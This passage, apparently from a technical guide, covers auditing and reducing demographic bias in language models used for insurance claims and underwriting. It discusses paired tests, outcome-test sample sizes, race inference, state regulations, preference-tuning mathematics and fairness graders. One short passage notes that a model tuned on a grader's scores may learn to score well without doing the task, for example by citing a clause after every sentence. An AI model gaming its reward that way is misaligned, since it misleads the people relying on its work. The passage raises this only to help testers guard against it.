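The best evidence on which files to choose comes from police dispatch. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked for a priority from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialist response). They wrote 15 pairs of calls, each in both English and Mandarin Chinese. In the religion and race pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black suspect, and the other left that detail out. The gender pairs swapped a man for a woman. Each model received each version 30 times, with varied opening and closing phrases, for a total of 19,800 outputs.

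Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. In these, the signal shifted the priority by an average of 0.015 levels, ignoring direction. The other nine pairs were ambiguous and included loitering, an abandoned bag and a person followed home. Their average shift was 0.207 levels. The priority moved by at least half a level in 34 of the 330 combinations of model, call and language, and all 34 involved ambiguous calls.

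This result partly reflects the design of the task, because the prompt defined level 4 as covering crimes in progress, which nearly determined the answer for a stabbing. The result should carry over to insurance for the same reason. If a policy excludes leaks lasting more than a few days and the owner admits to six months of dripping, the wording determines the answer, and changing the owner's name is unlikely to matter. If the evidence is an old stain, a loud bang and a vague note from the plumber, the wording doesn't settle the claim, and other factors, such as the name, could influence the decision.

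To find ambiguous claims, an insurer can ask three adjusters to decide old claims independently and keep the ones they disagree on. The test should also include a few clear claims to check that the model applies the policy at all. The insurer should report results for the two kinds separately. If changing the name on a claim alters 8% of recommendations on ambiguous claims and 0.5% on clear ones, and a fifth of real claims are ambiguous, the overall rate is 2%, but a test of only clear claims would put it at 0.5%.

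The direction of the shifts also varied. On average, a Muslim-coded description raised the priority of the call about the abandoned bag by 0.385 levels in English but lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. Averaging the two shifts would make the bias look much smaller than it is in either call. An insurer should therefore count changes in both directions and subtract the changes that occur when only the invoice number differs.

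The average shift for gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the shift for race was about half as large. An insurer that accepts claims in Spanish therefore can't rely on a test done in English. The most affected model shifted eight times as much as the least affected, so a vendor's test of one model is poor evidence about its replacement.

Guey and colleagues measured differences between versions but did not establish which priority was right. The calls in their study did not involve money, and developers have since replaced several of the models. The audit suggests where an insurer should look for bias, but not how much to expect.

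### How many real decisions an outcome test needs

An outcome test compares results across real claimants, so it can show whether the model wrongly denies more claims from one group because, for example, that group's files more often contain handwritten receipts. A paired test can't show this because it uses edited files. Before launch, the insurer can run the model on closed claims without letting its recommendations reach anyone, and compare those recommendations with the decisions of adjusters who review the files blind.

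The number of cases depends on the size of the gap. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' denial rates, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the test's *power*), which leaves a 20% chance of missing it. For denial rates of 20% and 25%, the sum in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475. Dividing this by the square of the gap, 0.05², and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,090 cases per group.

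The usual obstacle to testing is that some groups are small. An insurer with 10,000 water claims a year, 400 of them from one ethnic group, can reliably detect a gap of about 6 percentage points in a year's data, but not a gap of 5.

The specification's limit on wrongful denials is even stricter. The insurer needs about 2,300 covered claims per group to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate. If each blind review takes 20 minutes, adjusters would need more than 1,500 hours to review two groups. Most insurers will have to pool several years of claims, accept a verdict of "insufficient information" for some groups, and rely more on the paired test.

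### Inferring race from names and addresses

An outcome test also requires the tester to know who belongs to which group, and home insurers rarely record race. The usual solution is to estimate it. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) combines three pieces of information about a person:

P(race | first name, surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(address | race).

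The symbol ∝ means that the results for all groups have to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, first names, surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated.

For simplicity, this example includes only Black and white people. A woman has a surname shared by equal numbers of both. Her first name is twice as common among Black women as among white women, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in her neighbourhood. Multiplying these figures gives 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 for Black and 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 for white, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 3/3.5, or 86%. If the tester puts everyone like her in the Black group, about one in seven will be misclassified.

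The method's error rate varies between insurers because it depends on customers' names and on how segregated their neighbourhoods are. The method tends to identify Hispanic and many Asian customers more accurately than Black customers, because Black and white Americans share many surnames. An insurer can estimate its own error rate by averaging the probability that each customer belongs to a group other than the assigned one. Where the law allows, it can also check a sample of assigned groups against the groups customers report for themselves.

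If the errors are random, they shrink the measured gap. Suppose the true denial rates are 25% and 20%, the two groups are equally large, and the method assigns 20% of each group to the other. The measured rates are then 24% and 21%, so the gap falls from 5 points to 3. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 3,040 cases per group instead of 1,090.

The errors are usually not random, because the method uses the address and the insurer may use it too. In the earlier example of two territories, group 1 makes up 20% of customers in A and 80% in B. A crude method could assign everyone in B to group 1 and everyone in A to group 0.

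| Insurer's practice | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 10% of applicants in A and 20% in B, whatever their group | 6 points | 10 points |
| Refuses 10% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, wherever they live | 10 points | 6 points |

The insurer that discriminates by race gets the better result. Counting each person fractionally, as 80% a member of one group and 20% of the other, gives the correct 6 points for the insurer that refuses by territory, but only 3.6 points for the insurer that refuses by race. The real method is more accurate because it also uses first names and surnames, but the distortion remains wherever the estimate depends heavily on address. A low measured gap is therefore weak evidence that an insurer does not treat people differently by race, and the paired test is a better check.

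Names and addresses also reveal little about disability or sexual orientation. For those characteristics, an outcome test is possible only if the file records them.

### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado's regulator is the only one to have turned these ideas into a detailed statistical procedure. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would apply to life insurers that use external consumer data, or models that use it, in underwriting. The insurer would proceed in five steps:

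1. Estimate every applicant's race with BIFSG, using four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white.
2. Run a regression (a statistical model of how several factors relate to an outcome) on approvals, and compare each of the other three groups with white applicants. The insurer may control for policy type, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Stop if no difference is statistically significant, meaning that the p-value is 0.05 or more. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.
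4. Stop if the gap in approval rates is under 5 percentage points. For premiums per $1,000 of cover, which the insurer tests separately, the limit is 5% of the average.
5. Otherwise, look for the variables responsible. The insurer fits one regression with all its underwriting variables and another that adds estimated race. If the weight on any external variable changes, that variable counts as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer has to correct the problem.

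The third step favours small insurers. Suppose a company refuses 27% of its 100 Black applicants and 20% of its 5,000 white applicants. The gap is 7 points, but the p-value is about 0.09, so its testing ends there. Under Huang and Hooker's rule, the result would have been "insufficient information" instead. Errors in estimated race also make the test easier to pass. At the 20% error rate above, a true gap of 7 points would appear as 4.2 points, which is under the limit.

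The fifth step has the opposite problem, because the draft sets no minimum for the change in weight. Adding race to a regression almost always changes the weight on a correlated variable slightly, so an insurer that reaches this step will probably fail it. Traditional factors such as medical history can't fail, however large a gap they cause.

The first four steps work well enough for a language model, since they need only decisions and premiums. The fifth requires variables with weights. If the model produces a risk score, the insurer can test the score as one variable, but it can't isolate the effect of a single remark, such as a mention of a rented room on page 140 of a doctor's file.

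The draft made the first reports due on 1 April 2024, but the rule is still not in force. The life insurers' trade association presented its own version on 17 June 2024, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance still expected life insurers to start describing their tests in 2026. The June 2026 version that ResourcePro reported dropped that deadline, so the reports due on 1 December 2026 did not have to describe these tests. An insurer that adopts the draft's thresholds anyway should add a minimum sample size.

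### New York's three steps

New York's circular letter sets out a sequence of decisions for insurers to make instead of a formula. It applies to the life insurer's summariser but not to the water-damage model.

In step 1, the insurer assesses whether the system has disproportionate adverse effects on a protected class. If it finds no sign of them, it can stop. In step 2, it looks for a legitimate and lawful reason for the difference. If it finds none, it has to change the system and return to step 1. If it finds one, step 3 requires a documented search for a less discriminatory alternative that would still meet the insurer's business needs. If the search finds an alternative, the insurer should adopt it and return to step 1. Otherwise, it may use the system, but it has to monitor the risk and repeat the search at least once a year.

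Suppose the life insurer refuses 25% of one group and 20% of another. It may find that the summaries mention past unemployment more often for the first group. If unemployment has no sound link to the risk, the insurer fails step 2 and must change the prompt. Or it may find that members of the first group have higher blood pressure, which is a legitimate reason. In step 3, it might then discover that the summaries quote the highest reading in the file, and that a less discriminatory alternative, the average of recent readings, predicts mortality just as well with a smaller gap in refusal rates.

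Changing a prompt takes an afternoon, while rebuilding a pricing model can take months. That makes it harder for an insurer to argue that no alternative exists. But if the insurer tries 20 prompts on the same files and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap may be small only by chance, so the insurer has to confirm the result on files it held back.

Lawyers describe step 1 in slightly different ways. Gaul and Potesky limit it to effects on "similarly situated insureds", which implies controlling for risk. Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) also includes effects on any protected class, which would cover the raw gap. Reporting the gap both with and without controls for risk covers both readings.

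The regulator sets no numerical threshold and encourages insurers to use several measures, because the same gap can look quite different depending on the measure. If an insurer refuses 25% of applicants in one group and 20% in another, the adverse impact ratio (the first group's approval rate divided by the second's) is 0.75/0.80, or 0.94, which seems harmless. The odds ratio for refusals is (0.25/0.75)/(0.20/0.80), or 1.33, so the first group's odds of refusal are a third higher. For scores and prices, Alston & Bird mention standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between the groups' averages by the typical spread. An insurer should choose its measures and limits before it sees the results.

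Insurers test the classes they can identify from existing records or reasonably infer, and they don't have to collect new data about their customers. Gaul and Potesky note that the regulator mentions a surname-and-address version of BIFSG without endorsing it. For some classes, medical files are a better source than inference. For example, a life insurer can use them to identify living organ donors and compare the donors' outcomes with those of other applicants in similar health.

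### What LangFair measures

*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit, built at CVS Health, that insurers can use for some of these tests. Its main advantage is that it evaluates a model on the user's own prompts, so an insurer can test the summariser on claim files instead of general questions. It needs only the model's outputs, so it suits a company that rents access to a model and can't inspect the weights.

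The toolkit scores text for toxicity and stereotypes. It can also generate pairs of prompts that differ in words for gender or race, and compare the outputs' sentiment (how positive the text is) and similarity. For classification tasks, such as deciding whether to pay or deny a claim, it compares how often each group receives a given result and each group's rates of false positives and false negatives. The wrongful-denial rate in the specification is one of these error rates.

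Toxicity scores will probably be of little use to an insurer, since a wrongful denial can be polite. More seriously, the automatic mode runs the paired comparison only if it first finds words in the prompts that refer to protected groups. Its search could miss a file that contains the name Lakisha and an address in a mostly Black neighbourhood, but not the word "Black". Users can supply their own word lists, and an insurer should add names, streets and household terms, or build the pairs by hand.

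Bouchard and colleagues describe no measure for omitted facts. If two summaries are identical except that one leaves out the loud bang, they will score as very similar and equally neutral, even though the outcome of the claim may depend on the bang.

### Signs of a weak test

A high score on a public bias benchmark is the most common substitute for a proper test. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) ran six models on part of a well-known benchmark of multiple-choice questions, such as who stole some merchandise. When the text did not contain the answer, the models generally did well by choosing "unknown", which left too few other answers for the fairness measures to be informative. A claims model can similarly avoid a decision by recommending further investigation. This delays the claimant by weeks, so the insurer has to count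 such recommendations as outcomes and compare them across groups. If a vendor's test report contains no policy wording, repair estimates or plumbers' notes, it probably describes a benchmark of this kind.

If no signal changes the model's output in a paired test, the model may be treating claimants fairly, or the cases may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Disagreements among the adjusters help to distinguish these explanations. If the adjusters agreed on every file, the test included no ambiguous claims.

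Boufaied and colleagues found that answers, including those that matched stereotypes, varied across repeated runs. A tester who runs each prompt only once may therefore record a biased answer that rarely recurs, or miss one that appears in a third of runs. Readers can recognise single-run testing when a report has as many outputs as prompts and gives no rate of disagreement between identical runs.

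In *Bias Ahead*, Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) argue that unfairness in generated text can lie in tone, framing and omissions, which standard fairness measures don't capture. They read 4,500 answers to sensitive questions from three small models and found many that were factually correct but ignored the personal or ethical side of the question. An insurer can measure omissions by having an adjuster list, before the test, perhaps ten facts in each file that could affect the decision, including those that help the claimant. The tester then checks which facts each summary contains. If a fact such as a loud bang appears in 95% of summaries when the files use one set of names and 80% when they use another, the summariser has failed, even if every recommendation was the same and a report covering only decisions would miss the problem.

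A test result applies only to the system that the insurer tested. Gaul and Potesky explain that New York's regulator expects new tests at regular intervals and after any material update, and Rodriguez reported that Connecticut has proposed something similar for claims. A mismatch between the model version in the test report and the one in the production logs is a warning sign that the result may no longer apply. A new prompt, a different retrieval source or a change to the filter that removes names can matter as much as a new model. The insurer should therefore keep the 280 files ready to rerun, with some that the vendor has never seen, and hold back each update until the results are in. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the insurer can't test the new one before it goes into use.

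## What preference tuning can and cannot encode

If the paired test shows that the water-damage model recommends denial more often when the claimant's name changes, the insurer or its vendor could ask adjusters which recommendations are better and tune the model on their judgments. What the model would learn depends on how training turns those judgments into changes in its output, and the mathematics can be shown with a single claim.

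### From two drafts to a tuned model

The process begins with a claim file. The model writes two draft recommendations, say one to pay for the kitchen leak and one to deny it as gradual seepage, and an adjuster labels one of them as better. For an application, the labeller would be an underwriter. The formulas use these symbols:

- x is the file, together with the instruction to the model.
- y₁ is the draft that the labeller preferred, and y₂ is the other one.
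- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes draft y for file x, and π(y | x) is the same probability for the model in training.
- r(x, y) is the *reward*, a score for draft y on file x.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour.

The *Bradley-Terry model* links scores to labels. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ as

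P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of about 1.39 gives 80%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 points to both drafts of a file would not change the probability.

The older method of tuning has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, often a copy of the language model that outputs a number, to minimise

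−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

averaged over all labelled pairs. This loss is small when the preferred draft scores well above the other. The developer then tunes the language model to write drafts with a high average value of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)].

The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small β lets the reward dominate.

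Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, tunes the language model directly on the labelled pairs by minimising the average of

−log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)]).

Each logarithm inside σ compares how likely a draft is now with how likely it was before training. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred draft more likely relative to the rejected one, and it adjusts most for pairs that the model has moved in the wrong direction. Both methods aim at the same final model, but DPO is simpler to run, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

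### How a ten-point gap passes through training

Take a set of water claims that are equally ambiguous for two groups of claimants. Past adjusters preferred the approving draft 80% of the time for group A and 70% of the time for group B. The starting model approves half the claims in each group. (The figures are invented.)

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give a formula for the model that either method would produce if training worked perfectly. If q is the share of labellers who prefer y₁, then

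π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] × [q/(1 − q)]^(1/β).

The tuned odds are the starting odds multiplied by the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/β. In the example, the starting odds are 1, and the labellers' odds of approval are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for group A and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for group B. With β = 1, the tuned odds equal the labellers' odds. With β = 0.5, training squares the labellers' odds, giving 16 for group A and 5.44 for group B.

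| β | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Approval rates, B ÷ A | Denial rates, B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 84.5% | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.98% | 0.9998 | about 220 |

Whether halving β makes the model fairer depends on the measure. The ratio of approval rates moves closer to 1, but the ratio of denial rates rises from 1.5 to about 2.6. Per 1,000 claims in each group, denials fall from 200 to 59 in group A and from 300 to 155 in group B. Group B gains 145 approvals, yet its share of all denials rises from 60% to about 73%. An engineer who lowered β to make the recommendations more decisive would change all these figures without changing any labels.

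The effect is worse when the labellers favour approval for one group and denial for the other. If they preferred approval 55% of the time for group A and 45% for group B, a model tuned with β = 0.1 would recommend approval 88% of the time for group A and 12% for group B, widening a 10-point gap to 76 points.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that standard tuning reproduces the labellers' proportions only if β is 1 and the starting model gives the drafts equal probability. They propose another penalty that reproduces the proportions for any starting model. Matching the proportions is sensible for questions of taste, but a claims department should not aim for it. Reproducing 80% and 70% would preserve the gap between the groups, and approving 80% of identical claims means choosing at random which 20% not to approve.

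Real models may miss the training target given in the table. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested several tuned models, now old and small, and most gave the preferred output the higher probability less than 60% of the time. Tuning rarely reversed a wrong initial ranking. The formula helps explain this because it includes the starting odds. If the starting model gives the approving draft a 1% chance, labels that favour it 80% of the time raise that chance only to about 4% when β = 1. Whole drafts often start with such uneven odds, possibly because longer texts are less probable, as when a long denial letter is compared with a short approval.

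The formula also requires the true share of labellers who prefer each draft, but an insurer will usually have only one label per file, so the model has to learn that share from similar files. If those files still contain names, the names can contribute to the similarity.

### What a labeller cannot put into a label

The specification for the water-damage model allows a difference of at most 1 percentage point between groups in wrongful denials. Ji and colleagues write limits of this kind as

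|P(output in U | group A) − P(output in U | group B)| ≤ α,

where U is a set of outputs, such as denials, and α is the tolerance. Such a limit applies to rates across thousands of files. The preference loss is an average of separate terms, and each term contains one file and two drafts. Since no term contains the groups' rates, training can reach its minimum whether or not the limit holds.

In the example, every label may be defensible on its own, because the claims are ambiguous and a careful adjuster could decide either way. A manager who audited the labels one by one would find nothing to correct, since the gap between groups exists only in the totals. Labellers could close the gap by approving weaker claims from group B until the totals matched, but they would then be treating claimants differently because of their group.

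Labels also reflect past practice. The easiest way to get them is to take old files and treat the adjuster's decision as the preferred answer. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) used a related method, ordinary fine-tuning, on millions of past warranty claims. They counted an output as a success when it matched what staff had done, and it nearly matched in about 80% of the cases evaluated. This standard is reasonable for choosing how to repair an air conditioner, but on contested water claims a model could score well by imitating a biased adjuster.

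Costs can affect labels too. If a company tracks its adjusters' average payments, the adjusters have a reason to prefer the draft that leads to a lower payment in a doubtful case.

Adjusters may also disagree about what the policy means. One office might treat an old stain as proof of a gradual leak while another does not, and a single reward would average the two. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that a model tuned on averaged preferences agreed with the best-served group of preferences 56% of the time and with the worst-served group 40% of the time. Training separate rewards narrowed that gap, but an insurer can't let the same clause mean different things in different offices. It has to decide what the clause means and write that down before anyone labels a draft.

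Rules also differ between states and change over time, as several did in 2026, but a model's weights stay fixed after training. A vendor could train a small set of add-on weights for each market using low-rank adaptation, as Mo and colleagues did to tune their model. But each set would need its own labels and tests, and the vendor would have to repeat the work when a rule changed or the developer retired the underlying model. Replacing a document in the retrieval store takes minutes, and an examiner can read the document.

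Labellers can't judge actuarial justification either, but for a different reason. Suppose 5% of houses with original plumbing and 3% of houses with new pipes have a $10,000 water claim each year. The expected costs are $500 and $300, which justifies a $200 surcharge. An underwriter who compares two drafts about one old house can't see this difference, because most houses of both kinds have no claim. By the sample-size formula used for outcome tests, the insurer would need a year of data on about 1,500 houses of each kind to detect the difference reliably. A label in favour of the surcharge records the underwriter's belief about old pipes. That belief may well be right, but 10,000 such labels would only measure it more precisely, without adding any information about losses.

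### What tuning can teach

Many good habits in claims work are visible in a single file, and these are what tuning can teach. For the kitchen leak, an adjuster could compare drafts that differ in the following ways:

- *Citing policy terms.* One draft mentions "the seepage exclusion". The other quotes the clause and gives the page of the plumber's note that bears on it.
- *Ignoring irrelevant personal details.* One draft opens with the owner's job and accent, and the other with the date of the leak.
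- *Asking for missing facts.* One draft assumes that the pipe had leaked for weeks. The other asks the plumber whether the break was fresh.
- *Referring doubtful cases.* One draft recommends denial on thin evidence, and the other sends the claim to a senior adjuster and explains what is in doubt.

The labeller can pick the better draft in each pair without loss data or a count of other claimants, and would make much the same choice in most states.

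Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, has trained insurance models with several of these aims. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes training examples for underwriting and claims that extract the facts, identify the risk, find the rule and draw the conclusion, in that order. Other examples require the model to cite clauses and check its answer against them. To teach the model when to decline, the team had another model check answers built from frequently asked questions and used the inconsistent ones as examples for refusal.

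The final stage of training used two kinds of reward. Software checked answers with a definite solution, such as actuarial calculations, and a second language model scored answers to open questions for factuality, professionalism and expression. The largest model had a hallucination rate of 0.6% on a standard test, which suggests that an insurer can train for faithfulness to documents. But neither kind of reward compares groups of customers, so a model could score well on both and still refer one group's claims more often than another's.

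Referral could also resolve the problem in the 80% and 70% example, where the adjusters chose between only two drafts. If a third draft referred the claim because the evidence was balanced, they might prefer it for both groups. The company would then have to include referrals in its outcome test.

A team using DPO should also balance the number of comparisons across pairs of outputs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) includes a toy experiment with three possible outputs and a model with one adjustable number. When each pair had ten comparisons, DPO gave the second output the highest probability, 0.48. When one pair had 50 comparisons and the others had five each, the first output had the highest probability, 0.47, and the second had the lowest. The effect may be smaller in a language model, which is far more flexible. Still, a team takes a needless risk if it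 compares "pay" with "deny" ten times as often as it compares either with "refer".

An insurer can request all four habits in a prompt, and should try that before tuning anything. Tuning is more likely to be worthwhile when the standard is easier to recognise than to write down. Few adjusters could define how much doubt justifies a referral, but they could probably sort a hundred examples easily.

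### Paired examples with equal labels

A vendor can try to stop names from affecting recommendations by training on two versions of each file that differ only in the name and carry the same label. The labels then add no gap, but by the formula, a gap in the starting model remains. Suppose the starting model approves 60% of claims with group A's names and 50% with group B's. If labellers prefer approval 80% of the time for both and β = 1, the tuned model approves 86% and 80%. Group A's odds of approval are still 1.5 times group B's. If labellers are evenly split, the rates stay at 60% and 50%.

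Marking the approving and denying drafts as equally good doesn't remove the starting model's bias either. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that on tied pairs the ideal DPO model keeps the starting model's odds between the two drafts. They also tested two variants that handle ties explicitly by pushing the margin between the drafts towards zero. That margin measures how far the odds have moved from the starting model's, so a margin of zero leaves the old bias in place.

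Equal labels are therefore weakest on ambiguous claims, and Guey and colleagues' audit of police dispatch found the largest shifts on ambiguous calls. The formula treats each file separately, but a model trained on thousands of swapped names might learn to ignore names in general. Only an experiment can show whether it does.

A more direct repair is to equalise the expected reward across two versions of a prompt that differ in a demographic detail. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes this after finding that standard reinforcement training for following instructions perpetuates bias. The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each pair by whether the demographic detail affects what a correct answer requires. An insurer would need to label details such as a claimant's wheelchair in the same way.

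Changing one detail in a training pair also leaves related details unchanged. If a pair changes the claimant's name but keeps the neighbourhood, dialect and handwritten receipts, the model learns nothing about those signals from that pair. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) compares this simple flip with a method in which a language model also changes any features it classifies as affected by the attribute. But rewriting all these details to match a new name may fill the file with stereotypes.

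### Written rules and a grading model

A company can instead write down its rules and have a second model grade outputs against them. Its lawyers can then read the standard, which they can't do when it is implicit in thousands of labels, and the company can regrade old drafts when a rule changes.

In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to grade reasoning for fairness, using 255,000 reasoning steps that a language model had labelled as biased or unbiased. Their system leaves the deciding model unchanged. It generates 32 chains of reasoning about each case and gives more weight in the final vote to answers whose reasoning scores better.

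In a check of 100 steps, the model's labels matched human labels 75% of the time, while people agreed with one another 88% of the time. The model sometimes marked a step as biased because it named a group, and it missed bias that was only implied. A similar grader for claims could penalise an accurate note about a ruined wheelchair and accept a remark that the owner's account "seems rehearsed".

The grader also weighted every reasoning step equally, whether or not the decision depended on it. In one criminal-justice case, it gave a score of 0.7443 to reasoning that mentioned a racial stereotype but did not use it in the decision, and 0.7450 to reasoning that did.

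If the insurer tunes the model on a grader's scores, the model may also learn to score well without doing the task properly. Zhu and colleagues penalised mechanical copying because a model can look faithful to a document by repeating it. If an insurer rewards clause citations, some drafts will probably cite a clause after every sentence.

### Penalties for gaps between groups

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, address the problem that no term in the preference loss compares groups. They train the reward model to minimise

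preference loss + λ × (gap between groups beyond a tolerance),

where λ is a weight that rises while the gap is too large. They prove that, under their assumptions, a language model tuned on this reward will be at least as fair by their measure as one tuned on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error.

Unlike the measure in the specification, theirs is, in its simplest form, the average probability that the reward model gives to whichever draft the labeller preferred. Suppose labellers prefer approval 80% of the time for group A and only 20% for group B, and the reward model reproduces both figures. Its average for group A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For group B it is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, which is also 0.68. The measured gap is zero, although approval rates differ by 60 points. This penalty makes the reward model fit each group's labels equally well, but it doesn't correct bias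 in the labels.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) defines group fairness as equal average reward across groups. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every reward for a given file changes neither the preferences nor the best tuned model. A developer could therefore equalize the averages by adding a constant to every reward in group B's files, without changing any recommendations.

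An insurer would have to write its own penalty, based on the probability that the model recommends denying a covered claim in each group. It would also need to determine reliably which claims were covered and estimate the group of every claimant in the training files. Small groups are a problem here too, because one error term in Choi and colleagues' guarantee shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size. Halving that term takes four times as many examples from that group. They recommend using the method alongside other safeguards.

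### Constraints outside the model

Software around the model can enforce some requirements whatever the model has learned. It can remove a genetic test result from a German applicant's file before the model processes it, reject a summary that lacks page references, and stop any denial from going out without an adjuster's decision. The insurer can also run calculations outside the language model. Mo and colleagues used their language model only to propose a corrective action from the complaint and its cause, and left financial modelling to a separate system. In home insurance, the language model could extract the age of the pipes and an actuarial model could calculate the price.

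External rules work only on what software can identify. A filter can delete a surname, but it can't easily detect that a summary casts doubt on one owner's account but not another's. A rule also can't fix a gap in denial rates just by changing the score at which the model recommends denial, because a single cut-off for everyone may leave the gap in place and a separate cut-off for each group would be disparate treatment.

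Most requirements therefore need more than one tool. The table gives the main place to enforce each requirement and what tuning can contribute.

| Requirement | Main place to enforce it | What tuning can add |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the current law of the customer's state | Retrieval for the text, a hard rule for clear prohibitions | Practice in applying whatever text retrieval supplies |
| Keep barred facts, such as some genetic tests, out of the decision | Hard rule that removes them from the file | Little, since a learned habit can fail |
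| Cite the policy clause and the evidence | Retrieval, with a hard rule that rejects missing references | The habit of choosing the relevant clause |
| Follow a set format and length | Prompt | Usually nothing |
| Ignore irrelevant personal details | Hard rule for names and addresses | Less attention to the signals that remain |
| Ask for missing facts | Prompt | Better judgment of which facts matter |
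| Refer doubtful claims | Human review | A sense of how much doubt is enough |
| Match premiums to expected cost | Separate actuarial model | Nothing |
| Remove proxy effects from a price | Separate actuarial model | Nothing |
| Keep wrongful denials low and nearly equal across groups | Human review of a blind sample, and correction of the cause | A possible repair, which needs a new outcome test |
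| Decide to deny a claim | Human review | A clearer draft for the adjuster |
| Set the tolerance and accept the trade-off | Human review by the named executive | Nothing |

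## What experiments show about making model decisions fairer

In theory, giving paired files equal labels leaves much of a model's original bias in place, but real models may behave differently. Researchers have tried four ways to reduce bias in models that make decisions about people: adding instructions to the prompt, preference tuning, scoring the model's reasoning before choosing an answer, and editing the numbers inside the model. Most of these experiments concern loans, jobs and criminal justice, so an insurer has to judge how well the results apply to insurance.

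### Insurance studies mostly measure accuracy

The study closest to claims handling is *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3,780 claim files for car, property and health insurance. Claims experts and language models broke policy terms and insurance law into rules that are either true or false for a given file, and the experts wrote the logic that turns those true-or-false results into a payment. A language model then wrote the claim files.

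The six models tested were right about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. Four claims experts who reviewed a sample matched the reference decision 97% of the time. Every model did worst at establishing what had happened and what caused the loss, which is also the hard part of the kitchen leak.

At least a fifth of these payment decisions were wrong, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups of claimants. Each base file has variants in which a changed fact reverses one of the rules, and the model should update only the judgments that depend on that rule. When a broader judgment, such as whether an exclusion applied, should have changed, models that had been right about the base file were wrong about the variant 29% to 40% of the time. To test for differences between groups, a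 researcher could add variants that change only the claimant's name or dialect, for which every correct answer stays the same.

*Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025), another insurance benchmark, lists "biased" underwriting and claims decisions among the common weaknesses of current models. It attributes them to a failure to connect business rules with users' needs, so "biased" here seems to mean ordinary error rather than unequal treatment of groups. If a vendor reports "low bias", the insurer should ask which of these the vendor measured.

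*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested 18 models that graded call-centre staff from real transcripts. Between 5.4% and 13% of their judgments flipped in counterfactual tests. Accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini had similar accuracy, at 81% and 79%, but their flip rates were 6.3% and 10.9%. Insurers also run call centres, although the people graded here were employees, not claimants.

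Few published experiments seem to compare how a language model treats different groups of insurance applicants or claimants. Experiments on mortgage lending are probably the best substitute, since lenders also sort applicants by financial risk and are not allowed to use race.

### Instructions against bias

The easiest way to make a model's decisions fairer is to add an instruction to the prompt. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested models on short hypothetical decisions, such as whether to hire someone or grant credit, and varied the person's race and gender. They found that telling the model not to let such characteristics influence the decision worked well.

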